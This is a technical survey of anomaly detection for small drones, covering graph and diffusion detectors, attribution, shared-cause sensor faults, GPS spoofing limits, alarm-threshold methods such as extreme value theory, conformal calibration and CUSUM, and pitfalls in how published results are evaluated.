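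A detector still has to turn the predicted noise into a score, and *Diffuse to Detect* offers two ways. The first stores noise predictions from normal flights in a memory bank and measures how unusual a new prediction is by comparison. The measure can be the average distance to the nearest stored predictions, the estimated density of stored predictions around the new one, or the number of random cuts an isolation forest needs to separate the new one from the rest. An engineer can look up the stored examples behind a score, but the bank takes memory and the comparison takes time.

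The other method trains a second network, called an energy-based model, to give low values to noise predictions from normal data and high values to artificial ones. This value is the anomaly score. Scoring needs only one pass through each network, so the method suits large amounts of data, but the score is harder to explain.

The memory bank stores predictions made from readings with no added noise, but test readings get one step of noise before the network makes its prediction. The paper's appendix shows that an ideal network would predict zero for any reading without added noise. Every entry in the bank would then be the same, and the score would measure only the size of the new prediction. With a real network the entries do differ, but partly because of the network's errors. A builder should add the same amount of noise to the stored and test readings, which would make the comparison meaningful.

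The paper also assumes that predictions for normal data follow a standard bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, but in the two-channel example, an ideal network's predictions would vary by only about 0.2 on each channel. A builder should therefore measure the normal range from held-out normal flights.

An extreme-value method sets the alarm threshold, and the scores on ALFA are close to perfect. The system ran on a workstation whose graphics card has 48 gigabytes of memory, so its speed there is a poor guide to how fast it would run on a small drone's computer.

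### TGTV: from a flagged window to a flight review

TGTV, Wang and colleagues' system from the section on data splits, also uses a graph to detect anomalies, but adds tools to help an engineer review the flight. It takes four-second windows of 48 channels at 10 rows a second and starts a new window every half second. The channels include 31 measurements, seven physical residuals, and four that describe data quality, since sensors report at different times.

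Temporal convolutions detect patterns over time by taking a weighted sum of the current reading and earlier readings at fixed spacings. For example, with weights of 1, 0 and −1 on the readings from now, 0.4 seconds ago and 0.8 seconds ago, the sum is the change over 0.8 seconds. If a drone is losing 1 metre per second of airspeed every second, that sum is −0.8 metres per second. Training sets the weights, and several branches with different spacings pick up both quick and slow changes. The sums use only current and past readings, but the data preparation fills gaps by interpolation, which can use future readings.

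Graph attention then combines information across sensors. TGTV mixes a fixed set of links, the same for every window, with a set it calculates from each window's averages, spreads and changes:

A = (1 − w) × A_fixed + w × A_window

The mixing weight w starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it. Links that change with the window can adapt when a drone goes from cruise into a turn, but they might also adapt to a fault, which would make the faulty relation easier to predict.

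The resulting features go to a forecasting transformer and a variational autoencoder, which calculates how probable the window is under its model of normal flight. The anomaly score is the forecast error divided by that probability. A normal window with an error of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5 scores 1, while a window with an error of 2 and a probability of 0.1 scores 20. But if the forecaster has adapted to a lasting fault, the error may be only 0.05. With a probability of 0.1, the window then scores 0.5, lower than the normal one. Adding the forecast error to a measure of improbability, or giving each its own threshold, would avoid this.

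Much of TGTV's design predates it. *Edge Conditional Node Update Graph Neural Network* (2024) describes an earlier detector, GTAD, that combined temporal convolutions, graph attention, and forecasting and reconstruction errors. TGTV mainly adds the explanation that follows a detection.

To find which part of a window raised the score, TGTV uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It cuts the window into six segments of about 0.67 seconds and recalculates the model's output for all 64 combinations of segments kept or replaced with data from normal training windows. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding that segment, over every order in which the segments could be added.

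In a simpler case with two segments, A and B, suppose the score is 1 with neither, 2 with A alone, 5 with B alone and 10 with both. Adding A raises the score by 1 if B is absent and by 5 if B is present, so A's value is the average, 3. Adding B raises it by 4 if A is absent and by 8 if A is present, so B's value is 6. The two values add up to 9, the full rise from 1 to 10.

TGTV also lists the five sensors that contribute most in the important segments. An exact calculation for 48 channels would need about 280 trillion combinations, so a practical method has to sample them. TGTV's settings specify four random orderings, so few that the ranking might change if an engineer repeated the analysis. A replacement segment from another flight can also create a sudden jump in speed or attitude that no aircraft could make, and the model may react to the jump instead of the fault.

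A language model, Qwen-plus, then writes the diagnosis from five kinds of evidence: the anomaly score and threshold, the graph links, the time segments, the top sensors and the flight conditions. It must answer "fault", "normal" or "abstain", state its confidence, and cite its evidence by identifier. The software checks the citations and numbers against the evidence supplied, and marks the answer invalid if they don't match.

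Three raters with a background in drone flight control compared TGTV's reports with ones from a language model without the evidence rules. The unconstrained reports scored 3.67 out of 5 for readability and 2.33 for evidence support, while TGTV's scored 4.67 on both. The rules keep the text close to the evidence, but if the attribution ranks the wrong sensor highest, the language model can cite it accurately and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with post-flight analysis, when an engineer has time to check the report against maintenance records.

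### Why a link or an attribution does not establish a cause

Attribution can point to the wrong part, as in a case from Deng and Hooi's water plant. An attacker falsified a flow sensor's readings but kept them within their normal range. The network had learned that flow and a valve's status rise together, so when the flow reading rose, it predicted a change at the valve. The valve's status stayed the same and received the highest anomaly score, although it was correct. The network had detected the broken relation, and the flow sensor was among the valve's strongest links, but an engineer still had to work out which of the two was wrong.

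On the drone, a dead engine and a blocked airspeed sensor could both put airspeed at the top of the list. If the engine had died, a failsafe that treats the top sensor as faulty would ignore the airspeed reading and keep trying to fly under power.

Changes in the links are just as easy to overinterpret. In an ALFA flight with an engine failure, *Diffuse to Detect* found stronger links between the autopilot's outputs and the wind and velocity groups, and weaker links from the inertial sensors to several other groups. The paper suggests that these links weakened because the inertial sensors had become less reliable, but ALFA's engine failures left those sensors intact. The links describe how the detector's network combines its inputs, so the change shows only that the network combined them differently once the flight no longer matched its training data.

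The correlations a model learns between sensors also depend on the control law in use when the data was recorded. After an engine failure, an autopilot that holds altitude may raise the nose as airspeed falls, while one that protects airspeed may lower it, so the correlation between pitch and airspeed changes sign. Two channels can also correlate because a third affects them both, as when opening the throttle changes battery voltage and airspeed.

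An engineer needs evidence beyond the correlation to establish a cause. After landing, the engineer could run the motor on a stand, or swap the suspect sensor and fly again. In the air, a short change in throttle can test whether the engine responds, if the drone has height to spare. Wang and colleagues describe their links and Shapley values as associative clues.

### One cause that corrupts several sensors

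Detecting faults by disagreement between sensors works best when only one sensor is wrong. For two channels with a correlation of 0.9, an error of +4 standard deviations on one channel gives a Mahalanobis distance of 9.2. If a shared cause adds the same error to both channels, the distance is only 4.1, because the false readings still agree.

On a small airframe, a single cause often affects several sensors. Kabaoglu and Sariel explain that vibration disturbs gyroscopes and accelerometers together. A voltage drop during a hard manoeuvre can restart the satellite receiver or the flight controller. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reports a March 2025 case in which vibration, possibly from a worn motor, led to wrong satellite-position and altitude estimates on one drone in a swarm of 540. The drone climbed to 196 metres, outside its permitted area, where its motors cut out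 automatically, and it landed 50 metres beyond the edge of the safety zone.

Duplicate sensors can also fail from a shared cause, like the covered pitot tubes described earlier. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a crewed airliner on which water entered two angle-of-attack sensors during rinsing and froze in flight three days later, stopping both vanes. In a vote among three such sensors, the two frozen ones could outvote the one that still worked.

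Magnetic interference can affect every compass on board at once. The AAIB (2020) reports that a drone crashed beside a railway in 2019 after taking off from a bridge with high-voltage cables beneath it. Its operator later found compass deviations of up to 140 degrees on parts of the bridge. A second compass on the drone would have been in much the same field.

The detector needs a measurement that the shared cause can't affect. For vibration, that could be motor current or an accelerometer on a separate soft mount. For power problems, it could be a voltage log from a recorder with its own battery. For a compass, the direction of travel from satellite navigation, corrected for wind, can help, but a hovering drone has no direction of travel. A camera that tracks landmarks would still work during a hover.

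Another accident shows that an independent comparison between sensors is only part of the solution. *UK drone crash leads to safety recommendations for pilots* (DroneDJ, 2020) describes a survey drone whose satellite-derived heading and compass heading disagreed in December 2019. The manufacturer attributed the disagreement to compass interference. The drone switched to a mode that required manual control. The AAIB found that it had drifted out of sight with the wind by the time the crew realised it was not responding to the return-home function. It then hit a house roof. The software had detected the disagreement, but its response relied on a pilot who did not take control in time.

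### Autopilot compensation and legitimate manoeuvres

Kabaoglu and Sariel describe a shifted centre of mass as another fault that the autopilot can hide. The controller keeps the drone level by running some motors harder than others, so its attitude may look normal. A graph network can detect the changed relation between motor commands and attitude, but a badly placed payload and a weak motor can produce similar patterns.

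For the fixed-wing drone with a partial loss of thrust, the missing information is the motor's actual power output. Motor current, battery voltage and propeller speed would help distinguish a weak motor from a heavy payload or sinking air. The operator can also weigh the aircraft before take-off. None of these measurements depends on the autopilot holding the aircraft steady.

A manoeuvre can cause the opposite problem by changing the normal relation between readings on a healthy aircraft. *Online Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Vehicles* (Khalastchi, Kaminka and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an elevator command, which mainly changes height in level flight but mainly changes heading in a steep bank. The paper's detector therefore recalculates correlations during the flight from recent readings. It compares changes in the readings instead of the readings themselves, and computes a separate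 Mahalanobis distance for each group of correlated channels.

In 15 simulated flights, the detector detected every injected fault and wrongly flagged 6.4 percent of normal readings. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence, because a single flag during a 35-second fault counted as a success. Each fault lasted 140 readings, at four readings a second, so a program that flagged 6.4 percent of readings at random would flag about nine of them and almost never miss a fault.

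Like the other models that refit themselves in flight, this detector can learn to treat a lasting fault as normal. A better remedy is to give it data about the manoeuvre, such as the planned turn and a bank angle from gyroscopes, so that it compares turns with other turns. Control commands alone are not enough, because the autopilot may open the throttle either for a planned climb or because the engine has died. The detector can use the flight plan to distinguish these cases, since the plan existed before the fault.

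### GPS spoofing that keeps the readings consistent

In GPS spoofing, an attacker supplies false satellite data so that the drone calculates the wrong position. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that false latitude, longitude and altitude can also enter through custom positioning hardware or an onboard companion computer. A sudden jump of 100 metres would conflict with the inertial sensors' readings, but a slow change is much harder to detect.

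Suppose the false position drifts to the right at 0.5 metres per second. The autopilot steers left to stay on its apparent route, so the drone moves left at the same speed. After ten minutes it is 300 metres off course, while its displayed position is still on the planned line. The airspeed sensor and compass don't reveal the error, because the mismatch looks like an extra 0.5 metres per second of crosswind, and the wind estimate adjusts to match. If the attacker builds up the drift over a minute, the inertial sensor readings differ from the satellite data by only about 0.008 metres per second squared, which is less than the usual offset error of a cheap accelerometer.

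If a healthy flight in a slightly different wind produces the same readings as a faulty one, no detector that uses only those readings can separate the two, even with a larger network or more training flights. Kabaoglu and Sariel suggest checking global position against actuator commands and the state estimator's output. That can expose abrupt errors, but the estimator already uses the satellite position, so if that position slowly drifts from the true one, the estimator's agreement with it is not independent evidence that it is correct.

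A downward-facing camera could measure motion over the ground and reveal the sideways drift, as long as it has enough light, visible texture and a good estimate of height. Matching its images to a map, or measuring distance from radio beacons at known positions, would give a separate position estimate. With several antennas, the drone could check whether signals that should come from different satellites all arrive from the same direction, though this can't detect false data that enters after the receiver. Each check adds weight and has its own failure conditions. Without any of them, a drone with only satellite navigation, an airspeed sensor, a compass and inertial sensors can't rely on its detector to catch slow, consistent spoofing.

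## Turning anomaly scores into alarms

A detector produces a new anomaly score many times a second, but a pilot or autopilot needs an alarm at a definite moment. Separate rules set how high the score must be to trigger an alarm, how long it must stay that high, and when the alarm ends. These rules affect the false-alarm rate and detection delay as much as the model does, and the builder can change them without retraining the model.

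The builder first has to define what counts as one alarm. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a paper on detecting movements with radio signals, uses a definition that also suits a drone. An event counts as detected if the first alarm comes between its start and a deadline. An alarm is false if it comes outside both the event and a short grace period after it, and only event-free time counts towards the false-alarm rate. For the engine failure in the running example, the deadline is 6.5 seconds.

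### From errors per reading to alarms per hour

Research papers usually give false positives as a share of readings or windows. The hourly rate is that share multiplied by the number of readings or windows per hour. A sensor that takes 50 readings a second takes 180,000 an hour, so if 1 normal reading in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the detector produces 180 false positives an hour.

The same false-alarm rate produces more or fewer alarms depending on how often a system checks its data. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) also accepts a rate of 1 in 1,000, but with a reading every ten seconds, or about one false alarm every three hours. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) calculates that, for a plant monitor that decides every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1 percent means about three false alarms a day and 1 percent means about 29.

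*Diffuse to Detect* sets its threshold on ALFA to flag 1 in 1,000 normal readings, at 50 readings a second. It reports zero false positives, but its two versions have an average precision of 99.1 and 99.4 percent, so some of the readings they flagged were normal. If the test flights contain 15 percent of ALFA's data, these precision figures imply roughly 30 to 50 false flags in about ten minutes of normal flight. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 30.

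These exceedances may not all be separate alarms. A two-second gust can push 100 readings in a row over the threshold, but a pilot would see one warning. Depending on how they cluster, 180 exceedances an hour could be two alarms or 180. If every exceedance counted as an alarm, limiting false alarms to one per 10,000 hours would require a threshold that only one in 1.8 billion normal readings exceeds.

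### Peaks over threshold

No builder has 1.8 billion normal readings, so builders have to extrapolate the threshold. The usual method, peaks over threshold, comes from extreme value theory, which engineers have used to decide how high to build dikes. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to anomaly detection in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*.

The builder takes n scores from normal flight and picks a preliminary threshold t, typically the level that 2 percent of them exceed. The amounts by which the N highest scores exceed t approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the distribution of the other scores. This curve has a scale σ and a shape γ, which describes how slowly the tail dies away. After fitting both, the builder calculates the threshold z that a share q of normal scores should exceed:

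z = t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1)

If γ is zero, this becomes z = t + σ × ln(N/(qn)).

Suppose 200 of 10,000 normal scores exceed t = 3, and the fitted scale is 0.5. The table shows how the threshold depends on the shape.

| Shape γ | Threshold for 1 reading in 1,000 | Threshold for 1 reading in 1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 81.6 |

With 200 excesses, the typical error in γ is about 0.08, so the data are barely enough to tell these three rows apart. This uncertainty matters little for 1 in 1,000, because the builder has about ten readings beyond the threshold to check against. For 1 in 1.8 billion, the thresholds differ sevenfold, and the highest might never trigger an alarm even when an engine has failed.

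The method also assumes that the scores are independent and that their distribution stays the same. Flight data break both assumptions, because neighbouring scores are similar and changes in the weather shift the distribution. Siffer and colleagues leave dependent data to future work.

In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) warn that the share of readings they aim to flag is not a guaranteed false-positive rate. They aimed for 1 percent, but their results imply that they flagged 2.3 percent of normal readings on one spacecraft and 19.9 percent on another. Some of the excess may come from a later step that joins nearby detections into one event.

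### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration doesn't fit a curve. It compares each new score with n scores from normal flights that the builder kept out of training, and calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The detector flags the reading if p is at most a chosen level α. The probability of flagging a new normal reading is then at most α, provided the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

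*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. A model that produced random scores would also satisfy it, while missing nearly every engine failure. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and new readings, so the false-alarm rate could still be high on a particular windy afternoon.

With n calibration readings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Readings arrive at the same rate in calibration as in later flights, so T hours of calibration data can support a limit no lower than about one exceedance per T hours. ALFA's 66 minutes of normal flight could support a limit of roughly one exceedance an hour.

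Exchangeability describes flight data poorly because a high score usually follows another high score and the battery drains from start to finish. One remedy is to treat each flight as a single observation and record only its highest score. If whole flights are exchangeable, and the threshold is the highest score from 99 normal flights, the chance of a false alarm on the next flight is at most 1 in 100. This bound holds for any dependence between scores within a flight, but lowering it to 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 normal flights. The bound also fails if the next flight is in winter and the others were in summer.

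In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) give more weight to past scores from conditions like the current ones. Without exchangeability, their limit on the false-alarm probability is α plus an error term. This term measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if the new score swapped places with an earlier one. A builder rarely knows how large the term is, so the guarantee can't replace counting false alarms on real flights.

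### Requiring several windows in a row

Wang and colleagues used the peaks-over-threshold method to set TGTV's threshold on validation flights, then kept it fixed for the test flights. Their accuracy, recall and F1 score together imply that TGTV flagged about 1.2 percent of normal windows. At two windows a second, that is about 86 false flags per hour of normal flight. A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

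If windows were independent, the expected number of times per hour that four in a row exceed the threshold would be

0.012⁴ × 7,200 = 0.00015,

or about once in 6,700 hours. The fourth window arrives 1.5 seconds after the first, so the rule adds 1.5 seconds of delay. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the general form, in which K consecutive triggers reduce a false-alarm probability of α to about α^K and add at least K − 1 samples of delay.

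But TGTV's windows are four seconds long and start every half second, so each shares 87.5 percent of its data with the next, and a single jolt appears in eight windows. If each jolt pushed all eight over the threshold, the 86 flags would come from about 11 jolts an hour, and each jolt would set off an alarm. That is more than 70,000 times the rate calculated for independent windows. Even if a flagged window were followed by another only half the time, the rule would produce about five alarms an hour. The builder therefore has to measure the alarm rate by running the complete rule on normal flights.

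Windows that don't overlap would remove the shared data, but four of them take 16 seconds, far past the deadline. They could still be dependent, because turbulence can last for minutes.

Results from other fields show that requiring persistence achieves less when disturbances last. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites a study of 316,688 hospital alarms in which a two-second delay would have removed 25 percent and a five-second delay 49 percent. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) simulated a monitor that checks 20 links between components in 151 overlapping windows. With a threshold that a single normal test would exceed 1 percent of the time, 90 percent of runs without a fault had a false alarm. Raising the threshold and requiring more consecutive exceedances cut this to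 10 percent, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest setting missed none.

A strict rule can also restart its count when one faulty window falls below the threshold. TGTV flags about 90 percent of faulty windows. If its misses were independent, it would flag four given windows in a row only 66 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, requiring four of the last five raises this to 92 percent but produces about five times as many false alarms. It also adds up to half a second of delay.

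Smoothing the score is another option. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (Khushiyant, 2026) studied 18 flights of a six-rotor drone, 12 of them with a chipped propeller. Each smoothed score was 30 percent of the new score plus 70 percent of the previous smoothed one. With these weights, the smoothed score covers half of a sudden jump in two windows but needs seven to cover 90 percent. A majority vote over all windows in a flight then identified every damaged propeller and wrongly flagged one of six healthy flights. The vote is complete only after the flight, so it suits maintenance review.

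### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A persistence rule ignores how far each score is above or below the threshold. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from every reading:

new S = max(0, S + ℓ)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it is positive when a reading is more probable with a fault than without one. The alarm sounds when the sum S reaches a threshold h. S can't fall below zero, so hours of normal flight can't make it strongly negative and delay the alarm when a fault occurs.

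Suppose a fault raises a residual's average by one standard deviation. If x is the residual in standard deviations, ℓ is x − 0.5, which averages −0.5 in normal flight and +0.5 after the fault. Starting from zero, residuals of 0.2, −1.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 give sums of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4.

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states that, with independent readings, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h readings, where h is the alarm threshold. At 10 readings a second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours means one in 36 million readings, so h = ln(36,000,000), or about 17.4. The detection delay is approximately h divided by the average evidence per reading after the fault. If that average is 0.5 units, the delay is about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds.

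The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so a tenfold reduction in false alarms adds 2.3 to the threshold and about half a second to the delay. Weak faults lengthen the delay far more. If a partial power loss shifted the residual by only 0.2 standard deviations, a CUSUM designed for that shift would accumulate 0.02 units per reading and take 87 seconds to raise an alarm.

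According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same average time between false alarms, provided the builder knows the data's distributions before and after the fault. A real engine failure also takes time to have its full effect on airspeed, so the first readings carry less evidence than later ones.

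Dependence between readings can make this calculation badly wrong. In an extreme case, the residual changes only once a second, so ten readings contain the information of one. CUSUM would count the same evidence ten times, and with h at 17.4, normal flight would set it off about every half minute. Correcting for the repetition would restore the false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 hours but raise the detection delay from 3.5 to about 30 seconds.

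Most anomaly scores aren't likelihood ratios. *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) allows other scores if their average is negative before the change and positive after it. A builder can do this by subtracting a constant between the normal and faulty averages. The e^h formula no longer applies, so the threshold must come from recorded flights.

If the constant is too low, the sum will climb even on a healthy aircraft. Khushiyant's CUSUM detected all 12 damaged propellers, after about 21 seconds on average, but it eventually raised an alarm on all six healthy flights. Khushiyant attributes these false alarms to the lack of a reset. Another possible cause is that each new flight differed slightly from the training flights, which would make the average increment positive even with healthy propellers.

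### Different thresholds for different phases

A single threshold can have an acceptable average exceedance rate and still be useless in one phase of flight. If the drone spends a tenth of its time climbing and all the exceedances happen then, 180 per flight hour becomes 1,800 per hour of climb. Separate thresholds for climb, cruise, turns and descent can even out the rate, but each needs its own calibration data.

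The software should take the flight phase from the flight plan where possible, since an engine failure can make measured height and speed look like a planned descent. A four-second window that spans a change of phase contains data from both phases, so the builder can calibrate these few seconds as a separate phase. The builder shouldn't switch the detector off during them, since an engine may well fail when the throttle changes.

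### Latching, resets and missing data

A latched alarm stays on after the score falls. Without latching, if a detector's residual shrinks once the model has adapted to a fault, the warning could disappear while the engine is still dead. Latching also keeps a brief false alarm on the screen, so the pilot needs a way to clear it. If a warning clears automatically, ending it only after the score has stayed below a second, lower threshold for several seconds prevents flicker.

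*Sense Less, Miss Less* pauses monitoring after each alarm to prevent repeats. On a drone, the pause could hide a second failure, so it is safer to keep scoring and merge repeated alarms on the display. The merging rule affects the reported false-alarm rate. Alcarria and colleagues merge detections less than six hours apart, which is reasonable for a spacecraft but would count all the false alarms in a one-hour drone flight as one. When a pilot clears an alarm, the software should reset the CUSUM to zero, or the old evidence may trigger the alarm again immediately.

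Missing data should count as neither normal nor anomalous. If the software treats a missing window as normal, a failing sensor connection can keep restarting the persistence count. If it treats the window as anomalous, every radio or logging gap brings an alarm closer. The software can instead hold the count or sum briefly, then report that the detector is unavailable. *Progress-Based Fault Detection* describes a similar approach for teams of robots, in which uncertainty grows during a gap until the software stops declaring new faults. In that work, gaps of tens of samples delayed detection substantially. Time without a working detector counts against the missed-detection budget.

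### Thresholds that adapt

Siffer and colleagues also update the threshold z as new scores arrive. A score above z triggers a flag and does not affect later thresholds, but a score between t and z joins the data for the next fit. A fault that grows slowly can therefore raise the threshold before its scores reach it.

Their version for drifting data is more likely to miss a slowly worsening fault, because it first subtracts a moving average of recent normal scores. If a fault raises the score by 0.01 per second and the average covers ten seconds, the score rises by 12 in 20 minutes but is never more than about 0.05 above the average. The detector in *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* has a related weakness, because the standard deviation in its score grows as the errors do. Fast adaptation to an anomalous period reduces repeated alarms, which Martinez Gil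 and colleagues present as an advantage, but it is an advantage only if somebody acted on the first alarm.

Limiting how much the threshold can change per update offers only partial protection, because small changes compound. Alcarria and colleagues allow the threshold to change by at most 5 percent per monthly window. If a drone applied the same limit every minute, the threshold could reach 2.7 times its original value in 20 minutes. A fixed upper limit is safer, as is updating the threshold only between flights, after an inspection has found the aircraft healthy.

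### An order of steps for tuning

1. Write down the limits on false alarms, missed failures and delay for each response, along with the rules for what counts as one alarm.
2. Divide whole flights into four groups, for training, calibration, tuning and the final test. Put the test flights aside.
3. Train the model and freeze it. Score the normal calibration flights and set a first threshold for each phase, by peaks over threshold or conformal calibration.
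4. Replay the tuning flights from start to finish through the complete alarm software, using only data that would have arrived by each moment. Include gaps, phase changes and resets. Count false alarms per hour and measure the delay for each failure.
5. Vary the threshold together with the persistence rule or CUSUM settings. Discard every combination that is too slow or misses too many failures, then look for the lowest false-alarm rate among the rest. A count of zero in a few hours of flight doesn't establish a rate of one per 10,000 hours.
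6. Choose a setting whose neighbours also work, and leave a margin. *RESCUE* (2026) tested failure monitors for robots with thresholds chosen to give 5 percent false alarms on validation data. On new data the rate was about 7 percent, while the robots could afford only 1 percent or less before the interventions cost more than they saved.
7. Freeze the thresholds, latching rules and limits on adaptation, then run the final test once. If the result leads to another change, the test flights have become tuning flights, and the next test needs new ones.

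## Testing the detector and judging what the results prove

A detector can score above 0.9 on every measure in a research paper and still raise more than one false alarm a minute. Before comparing published scores with the error budgets, a builder has to convert them into missed failures and false alarms per flight hour. The builder then has to check whether the test was large enough to support those rates.

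Most papers report three measures. Precision is the share of flagged windows that really are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty windows that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has 100 faulty windows and 900 normal ones, and the detector flags 80 of the faulty windows and 20 of the normal ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. Accuracy, the share of all windows that the detector classifies correctly, is 0.96, but a program that never raised an alarm would reach 0.9.

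All of these measures depend on the alarm threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers average the precision over all levels of recall. This ranking score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a perfect detector and about equal to the share of faulty windows for a random one, or 0.1 in the example.

### Windows, failures and flights

A detector might score a window every half second on a recording that continues for 15 seconds after the engine stops, which gives 30 faulty windows. If it flags only the first one and the alarm latches, its window recall is 3 percent, even though it caught the failure almost at once. If it flags nothing for 7.5 seconds and then flags every window, its recall is 50 percent, but it has missed the 6.5-second deadline.

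Scoring by failure event instead of by time window can change which detector scores higher. Wei and colleagues compared their AeroTSBoost with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on ALFA flights that neither had trained on. AeroTSBoost had the higher F1 by window, 0.87 against 0.81, but the random forest had the higher F1 by event, 0.84 against 0.77. An event counted as detected if any flagged stretch overlapped it, so an alarm in the last second before landing received full credit.

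Scoring by flight is even more forgiving. If one alarm anywhere marks a flight as faulty, a detector that raises an alarm every minute will be right about every faulty flight. Its false alarms will count against it only on healthy flights, of which ALFA has ten.

### How one lucky hit can count as a whole failure

Many papers score detectors using point adjustment, which counts every reading in a fault as detected if the detector flags any one of them. The reasoning is that one alert is enough to make an operator look. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the same predictions score an F1 of 0.32 before adjustment and 0.85 after it.

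Random guessing benefits most from point adjustment. ALFA's 23 engine-failure flights contain 2,282 seconds before the failures and 362 seconds after them. At 50 readings a second, a program that flags one reading in 100 at random would flag about 1,140 normal readings. An average failure lasts for almost 800 readings, so the program would almost certainly flag each failure at least once, and point adjustment would then credit it with detecting all 18,100 faulty readings. Its precision would be 0.94, its recall practically 1 and its F1 0.97, even though it would raise 1,800 false flags per hour of normal flight.

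*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which random guessing outscored leading models under this rule. Researchers have since proposed stricter rules. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested these using programs with no ability to detect anomalies, on 250 recordings that each contain one anomaly. Affiliation scoring, which gives a flag more credit the closer it lies to a fault in time, was lenient, typically giving a single random run an F1 of 0.68.

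Reporting only the best of several runs made this worse. One random run came within 10 percent of the best real detector's affiliation F1 on 11 percent of the recordings. The best of three runs did so on about a quarter, and the best of 41 on 98 percent. The ranking score was much harder to inflate, and even the best of 41 runs came that close on only 8 percent of recordings. Lyu therefore recommends measures based on precision and recall across thresholds, and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they tried.

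### What the published drone results measure

*Diffuse to Detect* has the highest published scores on ALFA among the detectors compared here. Its memory-bank version has a precision of 0.991, a recall of 0.989 and an F1 of 0.990, and its energy-based version has an F1 of 0.981. The paper also claims zero false positives, next to plots of a single flight, but a precision below 1 means there were some.

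These are affiliation scores, so random guessing would probably score nearer 0.7 than zero. Affiliation also gives partial credit to false flags close to a fault, so the true number of false flags could exceed the 30 to 50 estimated earlier from ordinary precision. The reported spread of about 0.005 measures variation across five training runs with different random seeds. A different set of flights could change the result far more.

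The way *Diffuse to Detect* splits its data is a larger concern. It assigns 70 percent to training, 15 percent to validation and 15 percent to testing, but doesn't say whether each flight was kept whole, so parts of the same flight may be in both the training and test data. The 0.990 result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a new flight until somebody repeats the experiment with whole flights held out.

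Another problem with F1 is that it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the paper's results on BASiC, the simulated sensor failures, an older transformer caught every faulty reading, but only 54 percent of the readings it flagged were faulty. The memory-bank version missed 6 percent of faulty readings, but 99 percent of the readings it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score is higher, 0.96 to 0.70, but a designer for whom a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm might choose the older transformer.

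TGTV provides better evidence about new flights, because Wang and colleagues held out whole flights. It has a recall of 0.902, an F1 of 0.920 and an accuracy of 0.973 by window. They don't list precision or false alarms, but both follow from these figures if F1 refers to the fault class and all three come from the same threshold:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.939

For every 100 faulty windows, TGTV then misses 9.8 and wrongly flags about 5.9 normal ones, a total of 15.7 errors. It gets 2.7 percent of all windows wrong, so faulty windows make up 2.7 / 15.7, or about 17.2 percent, of the test. False flags are 1.01 percent of all windows and 1.22 percent of normal ones. At two windows a second, that is about 88 false flags an hour. The earlier figure of 86 came from rounding to 1.2 percent. The assumption about F1 looks reasonable because 16.5 percent of ALFA's recorded time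 follows a fault, which is close to 17.2 percent.

Precision would be far lower in service, where failures are much rarer than in the test. If the engine failed once per 1,000 hours and the drone then glided for one minute, TGTV's precision would fall from 0.94 to about 0.001.

Wang and colleagues also tested LightGBM, a much simpler model that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its ranking score was 0.972, close to TGTV's 0.976. Its recall was lower, at 0.805, but the same calculation gives it only about 35 false flags an hour. The two models therefore ran at different points on the trade-off between misses and false alarms, and much of the gap in recall may come from the threshold. When the researchers removed any one of three components from TGTV, its F1 fell to about 0.53 to 0.55, well below LightGBM's 0.88. The components therefore depend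 on one another within TGTV, but LightGBM can do the task without them.

TGTV has a recall of 0.943 for verdicts on whole flights. The smallest count that gives this figure is 33 out of 35, but the data contain only 36 faulty flights, and a builder would need most of them for training. The figure probably averages repeated runs or includes several cases per flight, so a reader can't treat it as the result of 35 independent tests.

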